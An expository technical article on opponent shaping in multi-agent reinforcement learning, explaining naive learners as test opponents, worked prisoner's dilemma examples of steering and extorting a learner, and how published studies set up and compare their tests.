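# Naive learners as the test opponent for opponent-shaping agents, and what the results show

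## Naive learners, shaping agents and the games used to test them

Opponent shaping is a technique in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learning programs, or agents, act in a shared environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. When several agents do this at once, each learns partly from how the others play, so the way one plays now affects how the others will play later. Developers train a shaping agent to use that effect for its own benefit. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), an algorithm that computes its own update on the assumption that the other player is about to take an ordinary learning step.

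A naive learner improves its own play after every episode and treats everyone else as a fixed part of the environment. It is still the usual opponent for testing shaping agents. Researchers pair a shaping agent with a naive learner, let the learner update many times and record the reward each agent earns.

A co-player is any participant in the game other than the agent under test. A policy is the rule that gives an agent's probability of each action in each situation, and its parameters are the numbers that determine that rule. An episode is one play of the repeated game, for example 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, after which a naive learner updates. A trial is a sequence of episodes across which the co-player learns. Some papers use other names for a trial. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses "meta-episode", while *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent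 Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "lifetime" and divides it into "matches".

### The update rule

After each episode a naive learner takes one step:

new parameters = old parameters + learning rate × gradient of its own return, with the co-player held fixed

The return is the reward the learner collects over an episode. For each parameter, the gradient gives how fast the return would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Holding the co-player fixed means treating its policy as a constant in this calculation. Lee and colleagues specify that this is the policy the co-player used in the match just finished, before any update of its own. In small games, researchers can compute the gradient exactly. In larger ones, the learner estimates it from the episodes it has played, often with PPO (proximal policy optimisation),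 a standard algorithm that limits how far a single update can move the policy.

Published definitions give the same formula for naive learners but describe them differently. Lu and colleagues write that naive learners assume other agents to be part of the environment and "static between episodes", which attributes a false assumption to the learner. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, describe them as agents "not accounting for the learning dynamics of the co-player". This describes only an omission and on its own would also fit a player that never learns, but the update rule printed next to it excludes that reading. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, write that the environment keeps changing when it contains other learners, and that naive agents are "oblivious"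 to this. In their definition, a naive agent also chooses its actions from the current episode alone, while a learning-aware agent sees many past episodes.

The three definitions classify most players the same way. They differ on an agent that can see earlier episodes but still updates by the plain rule. Such an agent is naive by the first definition and a doubtful case by the last. Anyone who reports a result against "a naive learner" should therefore state how the learner updates and what it observes.

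If J(θ, ψ) is the learner's return when its own parameters are θ and the co-player's are ψ, the naive gradient is the derivative of J with respect to θ, with ψ held fixed. But the co-player has just observed the learner's play, so its next parameters may depend on θ, in which case the learner's return in the next episode also depends on θ through ψ. The naive update omits this second dependence. It therefore doesn't account for the learner's policy changing between episodes in a direction that an observer can predict, or for the co-player's ability to act on those changes or steer them.

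A naive learner can take into account the other player's reactions within an episode. A fixed policy may still be conditional ("copy the other player's last move"), and a learner whose return covers the whole episode can discover that defecting now brings retaliation in the next round. The learner does not account for changes in the other player's policy between episodes.

"Naive" therefore describes what an agent models, not the size or quality of its network. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a language model, the two-billion-parameter gemma-2-2b-it, as their naive learner. Its prompt contained the description of the game and the last pair of moves, and PPO updated the model after each episode to raise its own return. Meulemans and colleagues used the same recurrent network for their naive learners and their learning-aware agents, except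 that the naive learners' network could read less of the history. They also studied learning-aware agents whose policy consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

### Fixed, naive and learning-aware players

A fixed strategy, such as unconditional defection or tit-for-tat, never updates. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the co-player's last move. An opponent cannot change a fixed strategy, so the most it can do is find and play the best reply.

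A naive learner assumes that its co-player's strategy is fixed. When that is true, the learner moves towards a best reply, provided its steps are small and it does not get stuck at a local optimum. The assumption becomes wrong as soon as the co-player also learns, or adapts to what the learner did in earlier episodes.

A learning-aware agent has a policy or an update that takes its co-players' learning into account. Shaping agents are the main example. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption of a stationary environment with the assumption behind shaping algorithms, that the other players are learning agents. Developers can build in the second assumption by writing a guess about the co-player's learning rule into the agent's update, as in LOLA, or by rewarding the agent for its total payoff over a whole trial, so that the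 reward reflects the effects of the co-player's learning.

Khan and colleagues freeze their shaping agent's parameters before evaluating it, while the co-player's parameters change during the evaluation. This is the reverse of what the labels "naive" and "learning-aware" might suggest. The shaping agent still adapts during a trial because its recurrent network carries a memory from one episode to the next and resets only when the trial ends.

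Modern sequence models make the distinction even less clear. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup as a strict separation between naive learners that update on a fast timescale and "meta-learners" that observe those updates. The paper's own agents, trained against varied co-players, work out a best response within an episode without changing their parameters. Their ordinary play thus serves as a learning algorithm, and describing them by their parameter updates alone would miss much of their learning.

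### The games

Most of the tests use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose to cooperate or defect in each round. On the scale used by Lu and colleagues, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A player always scores one point more in a round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both score higher when both cooperate than when both defect. Other papers use different numbers with the same ordering.

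| Source | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Khan and colleagues | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The scale in Meulemans and colleagues adds 2 to every payoff in the first scale, so the differences between outcomes are unchanged and scores convert directly. Adding a constant to the first scale does not produce the scales with a top payoff of 4 or 5. A misprint in the appendix of Khan and colleagues swaps the last two values of the payoff matrix, which would give the lone cooperator 0 and make cooperation the better move in every round. Their results contradict the printed matrix, since two naive learners trained together ended at −2 each. The table above gives the corrected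 values.

Matching pennies is a purely competitive game. Each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. No strategy does better than random play against an opponent who plays at random, so the equilibrium score is 0 each. A shaping agent that scores more must be predicting or steering the learner's choices.

In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid (3 by 3 in the versions used by Lu et al. and Khan et al.) and pick up coins in two colours, one for each player. A player gets +1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the co-player's colour, the co-player loses 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, each has an expected reward of 0.

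The "in the Matrix" gridworlds are versions of matrix games in which players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then fire a beam at each other. The mix of coins a player carries sets its probability of each move, so a player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins has a 25% chance of cooperating. Khan and colleagues used an 8 by 8 grid with no walls and randomly placed coins. The original environment, from the Melting Pot suite of multi-agent tests, is 23 by 15 and has walls and fixed coin positions.

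Several papers also use Chicken, but its payoffs vary much more than those of the prisoner's dilemma, so an average score means little without the payoff matrix. Each player swerves or drives straight, and the worst outcome is a crash, when both drive straight. Each player loses 100 points in a crash in Lu and colleagues and 5 in Garcia Segura and colleagues. Lee and colleagues score a crash as 0, one point less than a player gets for swerving when the other drives straight.

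### Steering a learner: a worked example

Take the payoffs −1, −2, 0 and −3 and give the learner a single parameter, p, its probability of cooperating in any round. Suppose first that the co-player cooperates with a fixed probability q, whatever the learner does. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the learner an average of

−1 × pq − 3 × p(1 − q) + 0 × (1 − p)q − 2 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = −2 − p + 2q

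The slope of this payoff in p is −1 for every p and q. A learner that starts at p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1 drops to 0.4, then 0.3, and after five episodes it always defects. A more generous co-player raises the learner's payoff, but the learner still learns to defect because the co-player is equally generous whether or not the learner cooperates.

Now let the co-player make its cooperation conditional. After a round in which the learner cooperated, it cooperates with probability c; after a defection it never does. Over a long episode the co-player cooperates in a share cp of the rounds, so q = cp and the learner's payoff becomes

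−2 − p + 2cp = −2 + (2c − 1)p

The gradient is now 2c − 1, which is positive for any c above 0.5, so the same update rule moves the learner to p = 1.

The division of the gains depends on c. With c = 1, both players end at −1. With c = 0.51, the learner ends at −1.98, only 0.02 points better than mutual defection. By symmetry, the shaping agent's payoff is −2 − q + 2p, which is −0.51 when q = 0.51 and p = 1. The pair therefore gains 1.51 points per round over mutual defection, and the shaping agent gets 1.49 of them. This is extortion, because cooperation is the learner's best reply but nearly all of the benefit goes to the shaping agent.

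A learning-aware player in the same position could instead defect throughout. It would forgo 0.02 a round and reduce the shaping agent's payoff by 1.49, which gives it a good bargaining position if the shaping agent may respond by raising c. Lu and colleagues make the general point that an agent aware that its opponent can change policy could, in principle, punish an extortionist. A naive learner does not consider this option because it treats c as a constant.

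The arithmetic assumes long-run averages and a p that stays constant within an episode. Short episodes weaken the incentive to cooperate, since the co-player can't respond to the last move. Over 20 rounds the gradient shrinks to 1.9c − 1, so c has to exceed about 0.53 for the learner to move toward cooperation. Against the extortionist, whose c is 0.51, it would move toward defection. A learner that estimates its gradient from a few sampled episodes can also easily miss a slope of 0.02 in the noise. Most implementations adjust the log-odds of cooperating rather than p itself, which slows learning when p is near 0 or 1 but doesn't change the direction of a step computed from the exact gradient.

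The threshold also depends on the payoff scale. At c = 0.4, the learner ends up defecting on the scale used above. With the payoffs of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the gradient is 3c − 1, which is positive at 0.4, so the learner ends up cooperating fully. With those of Lee and colleagues, the gradient is 4c − 1 − 2cp, and the learner settles at p = 0.75. The same strategy leads to three different outcomes, which is a reason to be careful when comparing cooperation rates across papers.

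A constant c, as used so far, forces a compromise between teaching quickly and keeping a large share. Suppose a trial lasts 100 episodes, with the original payoffs, a learning rate of 0.1 and a learner that starts at p = 0.5. At c = 0.51, p rises by only 0.002 per episode and is still about 0.7 when the trial ends, so the shaping agent averages −1.11. At c = 1, the learner cooperates fully after five episodes, but the shaping agent still averages about −1.02. The best constant value is near 0.6 and yields −0.69. The shaping agent does better, averaging −0.55, if it plays c = 1 for the five episodes the learner needs to reach full cooperation and then switches to 0.51, which is just enough to keep the learner cooperating.

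Lee and colleagues found that a trained agent's influence also depended on its policy continuing to change. Their method, DUOS, learns an update rule that adjusts the agent's policy after every match, using only the agent's own experience. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4%. When they replayed the trials using the agent's final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so that policy could not have produced the cooperation it exploits. In the terms of the example, 16.4% against 92.9% corresponds to a c of roughly 0.18, below the 0.25 at which a learner on that payoff scale starts to move away from full defection. The comparison is loose because the DUOS policy conditions on both players' last moves, but it is consistent with the replay. If the agent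 stopped changing its policy after the fiftieth match and the learner kept updating, the learner would probably stop cooperating over time.

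## Why shaping agents are usually tested against naive learners

A naive learner updates its parameters after every episode with a fixed formula. A whole trial against it is therefore a decision problem for one agent, which standard reinforcement learning can in principle solve. This is the main technical reason for using naive learners as test opponents. Researchers also use them out of habit, to save compute, and to compare their results with earlier papers.

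### The trial as a single-agent decision problem

Reinforcement learning works best when the environment responds to an agent's actions by fixed rules. The formal model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent picks an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable. When the agent treats each episode separately, co-players that learn break this model, because the same behaviour brings different results as they change. Lu and colleagues restored it by widening the problem from an episode to a trial and including the co-player's parameters in the state.

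Let θ be the learner's parameters and ψ the shaping agent's policy, with e numbering the episodes. The parts of the problem are then:

- **State:** θ in episode e, plus anything else the learner's next update depends on, such as the momentum that some optimisers accumulate.
- **Observation:** usually the moves and rewards so far. In their matrix games, Lu and colleagues let their method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), see both players' policies, so nothing was hidden.
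- **Action:** the policy ψ for the next episode. In later methods the agent chooses individual moves instead and relies on a memory that spans the trial.
- **Transition:** the naive update rule, which turns the current θ and ψ into the next θ.
- **Reward:** the shaping agent's own return in each episode, summed over the trial.

The worked example in the previous section is a small problem of this kind. The state is the learner's probability of cooperating, p, and the action is c, the shaping agent's probability of answering cooperation with cooperation. The next state is p + 0.1(2c − 1), kept between 0 and 1, and the reward is −2 + (2 − c)p. In any single episode, c = 0 gives the highest reward, but it also lowers p by 0.1 for the next episode. The two-stage plan from that section (c = 1 for five episodes, then 0.51) averages −0.55 over 100 episodes. Setting c = 0 in the last three episodes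 raises the average slightly, to −0.54, because the trial ends before the learner's drift back to defection reduces the reward much. Meulemans and colleagues saw a similar pattern in trained agents, which first lowered the naive learner's defection rate and then exploited the learner towards the end of the trial.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, solved a simpler version of the problem. Their agent plays one fixed policy throughout each trial and changes it only between trials, based on how randomly initialised learners responded. No two players update at the same time, so each player faces a stationary environment. The naive learner is therefore correct to assume that its co-player is fixed during the trial. The learner can still be shaped, because training selected the fixed policy for its effect on learners.

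A naive learner's fixed update rule makes shaping it solvable in principle, but the problem can still be hard. Learners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel, so with B games a single action changes the update by only about 1/B. Meulemans and colleagues derived a training rule, COALA-PG, that adds up these small effects across the batch. When they trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, it defected from the start of the trial and failed to shape the learner. Khan and colleagues found a similar gap between training methods in the gridworld prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS earned 7.42 points per episode with ordinary reinforcement learning and 15.49 with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score well. A low score against a naive learner therefore doesn't show that the learner resists shaping, because the training method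 may have been weak.

### Co-players that adapt how they learn

This construction requires only that the co-player's learning rule stay the same from trial to trial, so the co-player need not be naive. LOLA's update is more complicated than the naive one but just as fixed, and Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS agents against it. They also used a learner that is given its opponent's next policy and computes a best response with a thousand gradient steps. The learners don't have to be identical either. If the learning rate is drawn at random for each trial, it becomes another hidden variable, which an agent with enough memory can infer from how quickly the learner changes.

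The transition function is no longer fixed if the co-player changes how it learns. Suppose parameters ω determine how the co-player learns, so that the new θ depends on θ, ψ and ω. For a naive learner or a frozen shaping agent, ω is constant. If the co-player revises ω between trials in response to the shaping agent, the same state and action lead to different results in later trials, and the experience collected so far no longer describes the current co-player. One could add ω to the state and treat a long series of trials as a single problem, but this works only if the rule for changing ω is itself fixed, and each run of the larger problem then takes many trials.

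Lu and colleagues note that when two shaping agents train against each other, their training reduces to independent learning one level up, which is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. They therefore began with matches against naive learners only and gradually replaced them with matches between M-FOS agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents trained only with each other could not leave mutual defection, while those trained in a mixed pool with naive learners came to cooperate. Their explanation is that without naive learners in the pool, agents no longer observe others learning and again face a non-stationary problem.

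Developers often need naive learners for training anyway, so testing against them is convenient. But testing a learning-aware player against a naive one assumes an unequal match, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that this asymmetry "cannot in general be taken for granted". They consider it more realistic for equally capable agents to try to shape each other.

### Do real co-players learn like this?

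The first shaping algorithm, LOLA, assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so its calculation is correct against a naive learner but wrong against another LOLA agent. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018), which introduced LOLA, also describes independent policy-gradient learning as a standard approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly says that developers typically train agents to improve their own policies "myopically", without considering how their actions affect what others learn later.

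This is good evidence about how researchers train agents. A test result is relevant to deployed agents only if those agents keep learning after release, and learn from their encounters with the shaping agent. Foerster and colleagues give the example of autonomous cars, where a company periodically retrains its policies on data from the whole fleet. The fleet learns between "episodes", but it pools data from a great many encounters. A shaping agent that appears in one of every thousand encounters contributes roughly a thousandth of the update, though many copies of it on the road would contribute more.

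Garcia Segura and colleagues write only that deployed language-model agents may "potentially" train on data from their interactions, and they mention continually learning models as an example. Neither paper identifies a deployed agent that, like the naive learner in the test, updates its parameters after every episode with the same co-player. Language-model agents generally run on weights that their developers fixed before release.

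An agent with fixed weights can still adapt within a conversation or a game. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapts this way and trained a new agent only against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt, so shaping doesn't require the co-player to update any parameters. Their networks were small and trained for this one game, so the result does not establish that deployed language models adapt in a way that others can exploit. A test against co-players that adapt without updating their weights would also need a different design, since all their learning would happen within one episode and disappear when the model's context is cleared.

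### Failure in social dilemmas, cost and comparison

Independent learning fails clearly and predictably in the prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the mutual-defection payoff of −2. The language models tested by Garcia Segura and colleagues ended exactly at the mutual-defection payoff. This baseline is low and well known, so any lasting change that a shaping agent produces is easy to see.

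The same feature makes the prisoner's dilemma a favourable case for shaping. Balaguer and colleagues tested their agent in 12 symmetric two-player, two-action games. They compared it with simple strategies, such as tit-for-tat and unconditional defection, and in one set of experiments with LOLA. Their agent did significantly better than the best alternative in the prisoner's dilemma, but only matched it in the other 11 games. A large gain in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence that shaping helps in games in general.

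Naive learners are also easy to set up and take little computation. In a matrix game, a tester needs only a starting policy, a learning rate and a number of updates. In the matrix games of Balaguer and colleagues, a trial took 50 learner updates, while training the shaping agent took 10,000 trials, or 500,000 learner updates. The version that used evolution strategies ran 256 copies of each trial, which brings the total to 128 million learner updates. An equally capable learning-aware opponent would need a second training run of this kind, and the test result would then also depend on how well that run went. A fixed opponent would take even less computation than a naive learner, but it has no learning to influence. Balaguer and colleagues criticize the common practice of evaluating agents only with fixed co-players for this reason, since it leaves out the people and programs that adapt to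 an institution's rules.

The computational advantage of naive learners shrinks in larger environments. In CleanUp-lite, a gridworld where two players harvest apples and share the work of cleaning a river, Meulemans and colleagues could not start naive learners from scratch because the learners would have improved too slowly. With language models, the naive learner is a model with billions of parameters that has to be fine-tuned during the test.

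In small games with exact gradients, results reproduce well. Foerster and colleagues reported scores of −1.28 for LOLA and −1.54 for the naive learner it played. Five years later, Lu and colleagues obtained −1.30 and −1.52 with the same payoffs. This agreement makes the naive learner a useful common reference, but papers use the name for different opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues gave it a learning rate of 1 and Balaguer and colleagues gave it a rate of 10, while Khan and colleagues used PPO on sampled games. A shared opponent also encourages developers to tune their methods to that opponent's weaknesses. Lee and colleagues compare methods more directly by reproducing each earlier method from its original settings, flagging any that fail, and entering them all in one tournament.

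### Who tested against whom

The main studies differ in whether the test opponent was new to the shaping agent:

| Study and method | Co-players in training | Co-players in testing | Learning-aware co-player tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, LOLA | No separate training phase; the agent learns during the match | Naive learners, itself, second-order LOLA, older algorithms such as Q-learning | Yes |
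| Lu and colleagues, M-FOS | Each test opponent in turn; for self-play, naive learners first | Naive learners, LOLA, M-MAML (which learns only a starting policy), a look-ahead best responder, itself | Yes |
| Balaguer and colleagues, The Good Shepherd | Randomly initialised naive learners | Naive learners; groups of people | No |
| Khan and colleagues, Shaper | Naive learners | New naive learners; a learner that stops updating; frozen shaping agents | Yes, in one small comparison |
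| Meulemans and colleagues, COALA-PG | Naive learners, alone or mixed with learning-aware agents | The same kinds of agents; M-FOS | Yes |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues, ShapeLLM | One naive language model per run | The same trained model | No |
| Weis and colleagues, mixed-pool training | Random fixed strategies and other learning agents, half each | Fixed strategies, a frozen adaptive model, other learning agents | Yes, trained the same way |
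| Lee and colleagues, DUOS | 40% self-play, 40% naive learners, 20% fixed strategies; later also purpose-trained opponents | Naive learners, itself, earlier shaping methods | Yes |

Six of the eight studies included at least one learning-aware co-player, so the naive learner is the usual test opponent but seldom the only one. In several of the six, though, the agent had already trained with the learning-aware opponent it was tested against. For example, Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS exploits LOLA, but they had trained that M-FOS agent against LOLA. Their result shows that M-FOS can learn to exploit LOLA, but not how an M-FOS agent trained on naive learners would do against it.

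The same question arises when both training and testing use naive learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested each shaping agent by having it play 100 games with the learner it had trained with. This measures the outcome the pair had reached by the end of training, but not whether the finished agent could steer a fresh learner from the beginning. They also varied the learner's initial tendency to cooperate, but trained a new shaping agent for each starting point. The training method worked from every starting point they tried, but the results don't show whether any one trained agent could handle all of them.

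Khan and colleagues went further and paired their frozen agent with newly initialised learners from the same distribution as in training, with the same kind of network and update rule. Success in this test shows that the agent did not merely memorise particular opponents. It is also evidence that the agent will succeed against other learners of that kind, much as a held-out test set provides evidence about similar data in ordinary machine learning. Claiming that the agent generalises to unseen co-players requires a test that changes something held constant in training, such as the learning rate, the update rule or what the learner observes.

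Some studies changed more than the starting policy. LOLA's 2017 tournament included Q-learners and other algorithms that do not take the gradient step LOLA assumes, which made it broader in this respect than several later tests. DUOS was tested against earlier shaping methods that were not in its training mix. Balaguer and colleagues tested their agent on people, but in a resource-sharing game rather than the matrix games. Khan and colleagues paired frozen agents that had trained only on naive learners. In the gridworld prisoner's dilemma, Shaper had earned 22.44 points per episode against naive learners. It earned 28.61 against a Good Shepherd agent and 7.32 against M-FOS, so its score against naive learners did not predict either result well.

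## Choosing the naive learner and running the test

A basic test should pair the finished shaping agent with naive learners it did not train with. The procedure below follows Khan and colleagues, but adds a check on the learner at the start.

1. Choose the naive learner's update rule, learning rate, starting policies and memory. Check that two such learners trained together reach the known result for the game, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.
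2. Train the shaping agent over many trials. Each trial begins with a newly drawn learner, which updates after every episode. The shaping agent updates only between trials, to raise its total reward over a trial.
3. When the shaping agent's reward stops improving, freeze its parameters.
4. Draw a new learner from the same distribution of starting policies, using a random seed that did not occur in training.
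5. Play a full trial of the same length as in training. The learner updates after every episode.
6. Record both players' average payoff in every episode and how often each pair of moves occurred.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with other learners, then repeat the whole procedure with newly trained shaping agents.

The shaping agent keeps its memory for the whole trial, while the learner starts every episode with an empty one. If the tester doesn't clear the learner's memory, the learner can observe earlier episodes and may no longer count as naive. The shaping agent needs to keep its memory between episodes because it holds the agent's record of how the learner has changed.

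### Exact gradients or sampled updates

In small matrix games the tester can compute the learner's gradient exactly. If both policies depend only on the last pair of moves, play moves between four situations: both cooperated, only the learner did, only the co-player did, or neither did. Let M be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one situation to another, s the probabilities of the four situations in the first round, and r the learner's payoff in each. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rounds less weight. In an infinitely repeated game, the learner's return is

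r · (I − γM)⁻¹ s

where I is the identity matrix. Software can differentiate this expression with respect to the learner's parameters. Meulemans and colleagues used the formula in their analysis of the prisoner's dilemma, and Lu and colleagues also computed exact returns in their matrix games.

Exact gradients remove sampling noise, so even a very small incentive has its full effect on the learner. However, the calculation uses the co-player's actual policy, which a learner could not observe in play, and it is practical only in games with few situations.

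For learners that rely on sampled play, noise matters most when the shaping agent offers a small incentive. In the worked example from the first section, the shaping agent reciprocates cooperation with probability c, and the learner's payoff has a slope of 0.02 when c = 0.51. Suppose the learner cooperates half the time and estimates this slope from long games with the simplest policy-gradient formula. The estimate from one game has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Averaging over 100 games reduces it to 0.14, which is still seven times the slope, so about 44% of updates go in the wrong direction. At c = 0.7 the slope is 0.4, and the same learner almost never moves the wrong way. An extortionist that does well against an exact learner may therefore get erratic results against one that relies on sampled play.

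The optimiser also changes how the learner responds to incentives. In the worked example, halving the incentive halves the learner's speed. Khan and colleagues used Adam for their sampled learners, as did Meulemans and colleagues in their prisoner's dilemma runs. Adam scales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the learner's speed depends less on how large the incentive is and more on how consistently the gradient points in one direction.

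A larger batch of parallel games gives the learner a better estimate but dilutes the effect of each action by the shaping agent. The shaping agent can also lose information, because if its memory follows only one game, it misses most of the experience behind the learner's next update. Khan and colleagues tried averaging the agent's memory across all the games in the batch. This helped M-FOS train faster in the prisoner's dilemma, but it made no significant difference to M-FOS in matching pennies or to their own method, Shaper, in either game.

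### Learning rate and trial length

The worked example shows how much a score can depend on the length of the trial. Suppose the learner starts as a full defector (p = 0) and the shaping agent keeps c constant throughout. After each episode p changes by the learning rate times 2c − 1, up to a maximum of 1, and the shaping agent earns −2 + (2 − c)p per round. Its averages over the trial are:

| Learning rate | Episodes | c = 0.51 | c = 0.7 | c = 1 |
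|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | −1.96 | −1.38 | −1.22 |
| 0.1 | 100 | −1.85 | −0.87 | −1.06 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | −0.88 | −0.72 | −1.01 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | −0.55 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 100 | −0.89 | −0.72 | −1.01 |

Once the learner cooperates fully, the shaping agent earns −c per round, so c = 0.51 is the best of the three values in the long run. But at a learning rate of 0.1, the learner takes 500 episodes to reach full cooperation at c = 0.51, compared with 25 at c = 0.7 and 10 at c = 1. As a result, c = 1 has the highest average in trials of up to 37 episodes, and c = 0.7 has the highest from 39 to 1,875 episodes. c = 0.51 comes first only in longer trials, and would rank last in a test of 100 episodes.

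Training on 100-episode trials does not reinforce a strategy whose benefits appear only after 1,000 episodes, so the first test should use trials of the same length as in training. Longer trials can then show whether the result lasts. In the gridworld prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues trained Shaper on trials of 500 episodes and later extended the test to 1,000. Shaper's reward per episode fell only slightly, from 22.44 to 21.94, so its result did not depend on stopping at 500.

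The last row of the table nearly matches the row for 1,000 episodes, because raising the learning rate tenfold has almost the same effect as making the trial ten times longer. A report should therefore include the learning rate, the trial length and the scaling of the learner's return. The formula used by Meulemans and colleagues sums discounted payoffs instead of averaging them. At their discount factor of 0.95, the weights sum to 20, so the learning rate of 5 in their exact-gradient experiments with LOLA would correspond to a rate of 100 on an average payoff per round.

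"One update" can also mean very different amounts of learning. In the Coin Game, the PPO learner of Lu and colleagues makes 80 passes over its data after each episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner of Khan and colleagues makes two passes with four gradient steps each, or 800 steps over a trial of 100 episodes. The language model in Garcia Segura and colleagues makes one pass over 100 rounds in groups of ten, or about 50 steps per trial.

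Shorter episodes weaken the incentive to cooperate. In the worked example, c must exceed 0.505 in episodes of 100 rounds and 0.556 in episodes of ten.

### The starting policy

With c = 0.51 and a learning rate of 0.1, the shaping agent averages −1.85 over 100 episodes against a learner that starts at p = 0 and −1.11 against one that starts at p = 0.5. Part of the agent's score can therefore come from the learner starting out half cooperative, rather than from skill at shaping.

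Lu and colleagues drew each of the learner's log-odds of cooperating from a standard normal distribution. About 95% of the resulting probabilities lie between 0.12 and 0.88, so their learners almost never start near full defection. Meulemans and colleagues set the last layer of the learner's network to zero, which makes every action equally likely at first. Their naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma therefore start with different internal weights but practically the same behaviour.

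A tester who wants a learner that starts by defecting has to choose its starting point carefully. If the learner adjusts its log-odds, as most do, its steps shrink in proportion to p(1 − p), and at p = 0 it would never move. Starting from p = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.1, it needs roughly 1,100 episodes to reach 0.5 even against c = 1, while a learner that adjusts p directly needs five. If an agent fails to shape a defecting learner within 100 episodes, the reason may only be that the learner could not move fast enough.

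When a game takes a long time to learn to play competently, testers may have to start with a learner that already knows it. In CleanUp-lite, Meulemans and colleagues started the learners as copies of the current shaping agents. According to their list of settings, they did this only when the shaping agents trained in a mixed pool, where a trial had five episodes. When the shaping agents trained with naive learners alone, trials had 100 episodes and the learners started from a fixed set of parameters.

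Copying the shaping agent to create the naive learner makes the opponent depend on the method under test. A better shaping agent produces a more skilled naive learner, so two methods compared this way face different opponents. For a fair comparison, the tester could save one set of competent learners and use copies of them against every method.

Garcia Segura and colleagues started from a pretrained language model, whose first moves depend on the wording of the prompt. They obtained learners with initial cooperation rates of about 75%, 50% and 25% by changing the letters that stood for the two actions.

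### What each player can observe

In Lu and colleagues' matrix games, the shaping agent sees both players' policies, so a high score shows that it can control a learner it knows completely. In their Coin Game, the agent sees only a record of the last episode, which is closer to what an agent could observe in practice.

The shaping agents in the work of Khan and colleagues and of Meulemans and colleagues must infer from moves how the learner is changing. ShapeLLM, the method of Garcia Segura and colleagues, records play in the prompt as the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome in the trial. The count keeps the prompt short but discards the order of events. After four episodes of 20 rounds, one more round changes the proportions by little more than 1%, so a recent change in the learner's behaviour is hard to detect.

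The learner's memory determines which strategies it can learn. A learner that conditions on the last pair of moves can learn to retaliate, while one that observes nothing can only learn to cooperate more or less often. Meulemans and colleagues gave both players the same network, so a larger or better network is unlikely to explain a win by their shaping agent. The shaping agent can still benefit from seeing a longer history and from training on the reward of the whole trial.

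### The settings of the four studies

The table compares the prisoner's dilemma experiments, using the runs of Meulemans and colleagues in which the shaping agent trained with naive learners only.

| | Lu and colleagues, M-FOS | Khan and colleagues, Shaper | Meulemans and colleagues, COALA-PG | Garcia Segura and colleagues, ShapeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds per episode | Infinite, discounted | 100 | 10 | 20 |
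| Learner's policy | Table of probabilities | Table of probabilities | Recurrent network | gemma-2-2b-it |
| What the learner observes | Last moves | Last moves | Current episode | Last moves |
| Learner's update | Exact gradient | PPO | A2C | PPO |
| Learning rate | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.00000141 |
| Updates per trial | 100 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Batch size for each update | No sampling | 100 games | 16 games | 5 games |
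| What the shaping agent observes | Both policies | Moves throughout the trial | Moves throughout the trial | Last moves and outcome counts |

A2C (advantage actor-critic) is a simpler relative of PPO that does not limit how far one update can move the policy. The learning rates are not comparable across columns, because a step of the same size has a different effect on a table of probabilities than on a language model.

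Garcia Segura and colleagues froze the model's original weights, stored them at reduced precision, and trained only small added matrices, known as adapters, and a component that predicts future reward. Their PPO settings also penalise the language-model learner for moving too far from the original model. The learner therefore does not maximise its game payoff alone, and the penalty may slow its response to the shaping agent.

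The learner's settings can bias the test. Khan and colleagues included the learner's learning rate and discount factor in the search they used to optimise the shaping methods. They tried learning rates of 0.0025, 0.02, 0.1 and 1, and used 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. If they chose that rate because the shaping agents scored best with it, they tested the agents against an unusually favourable opponent.

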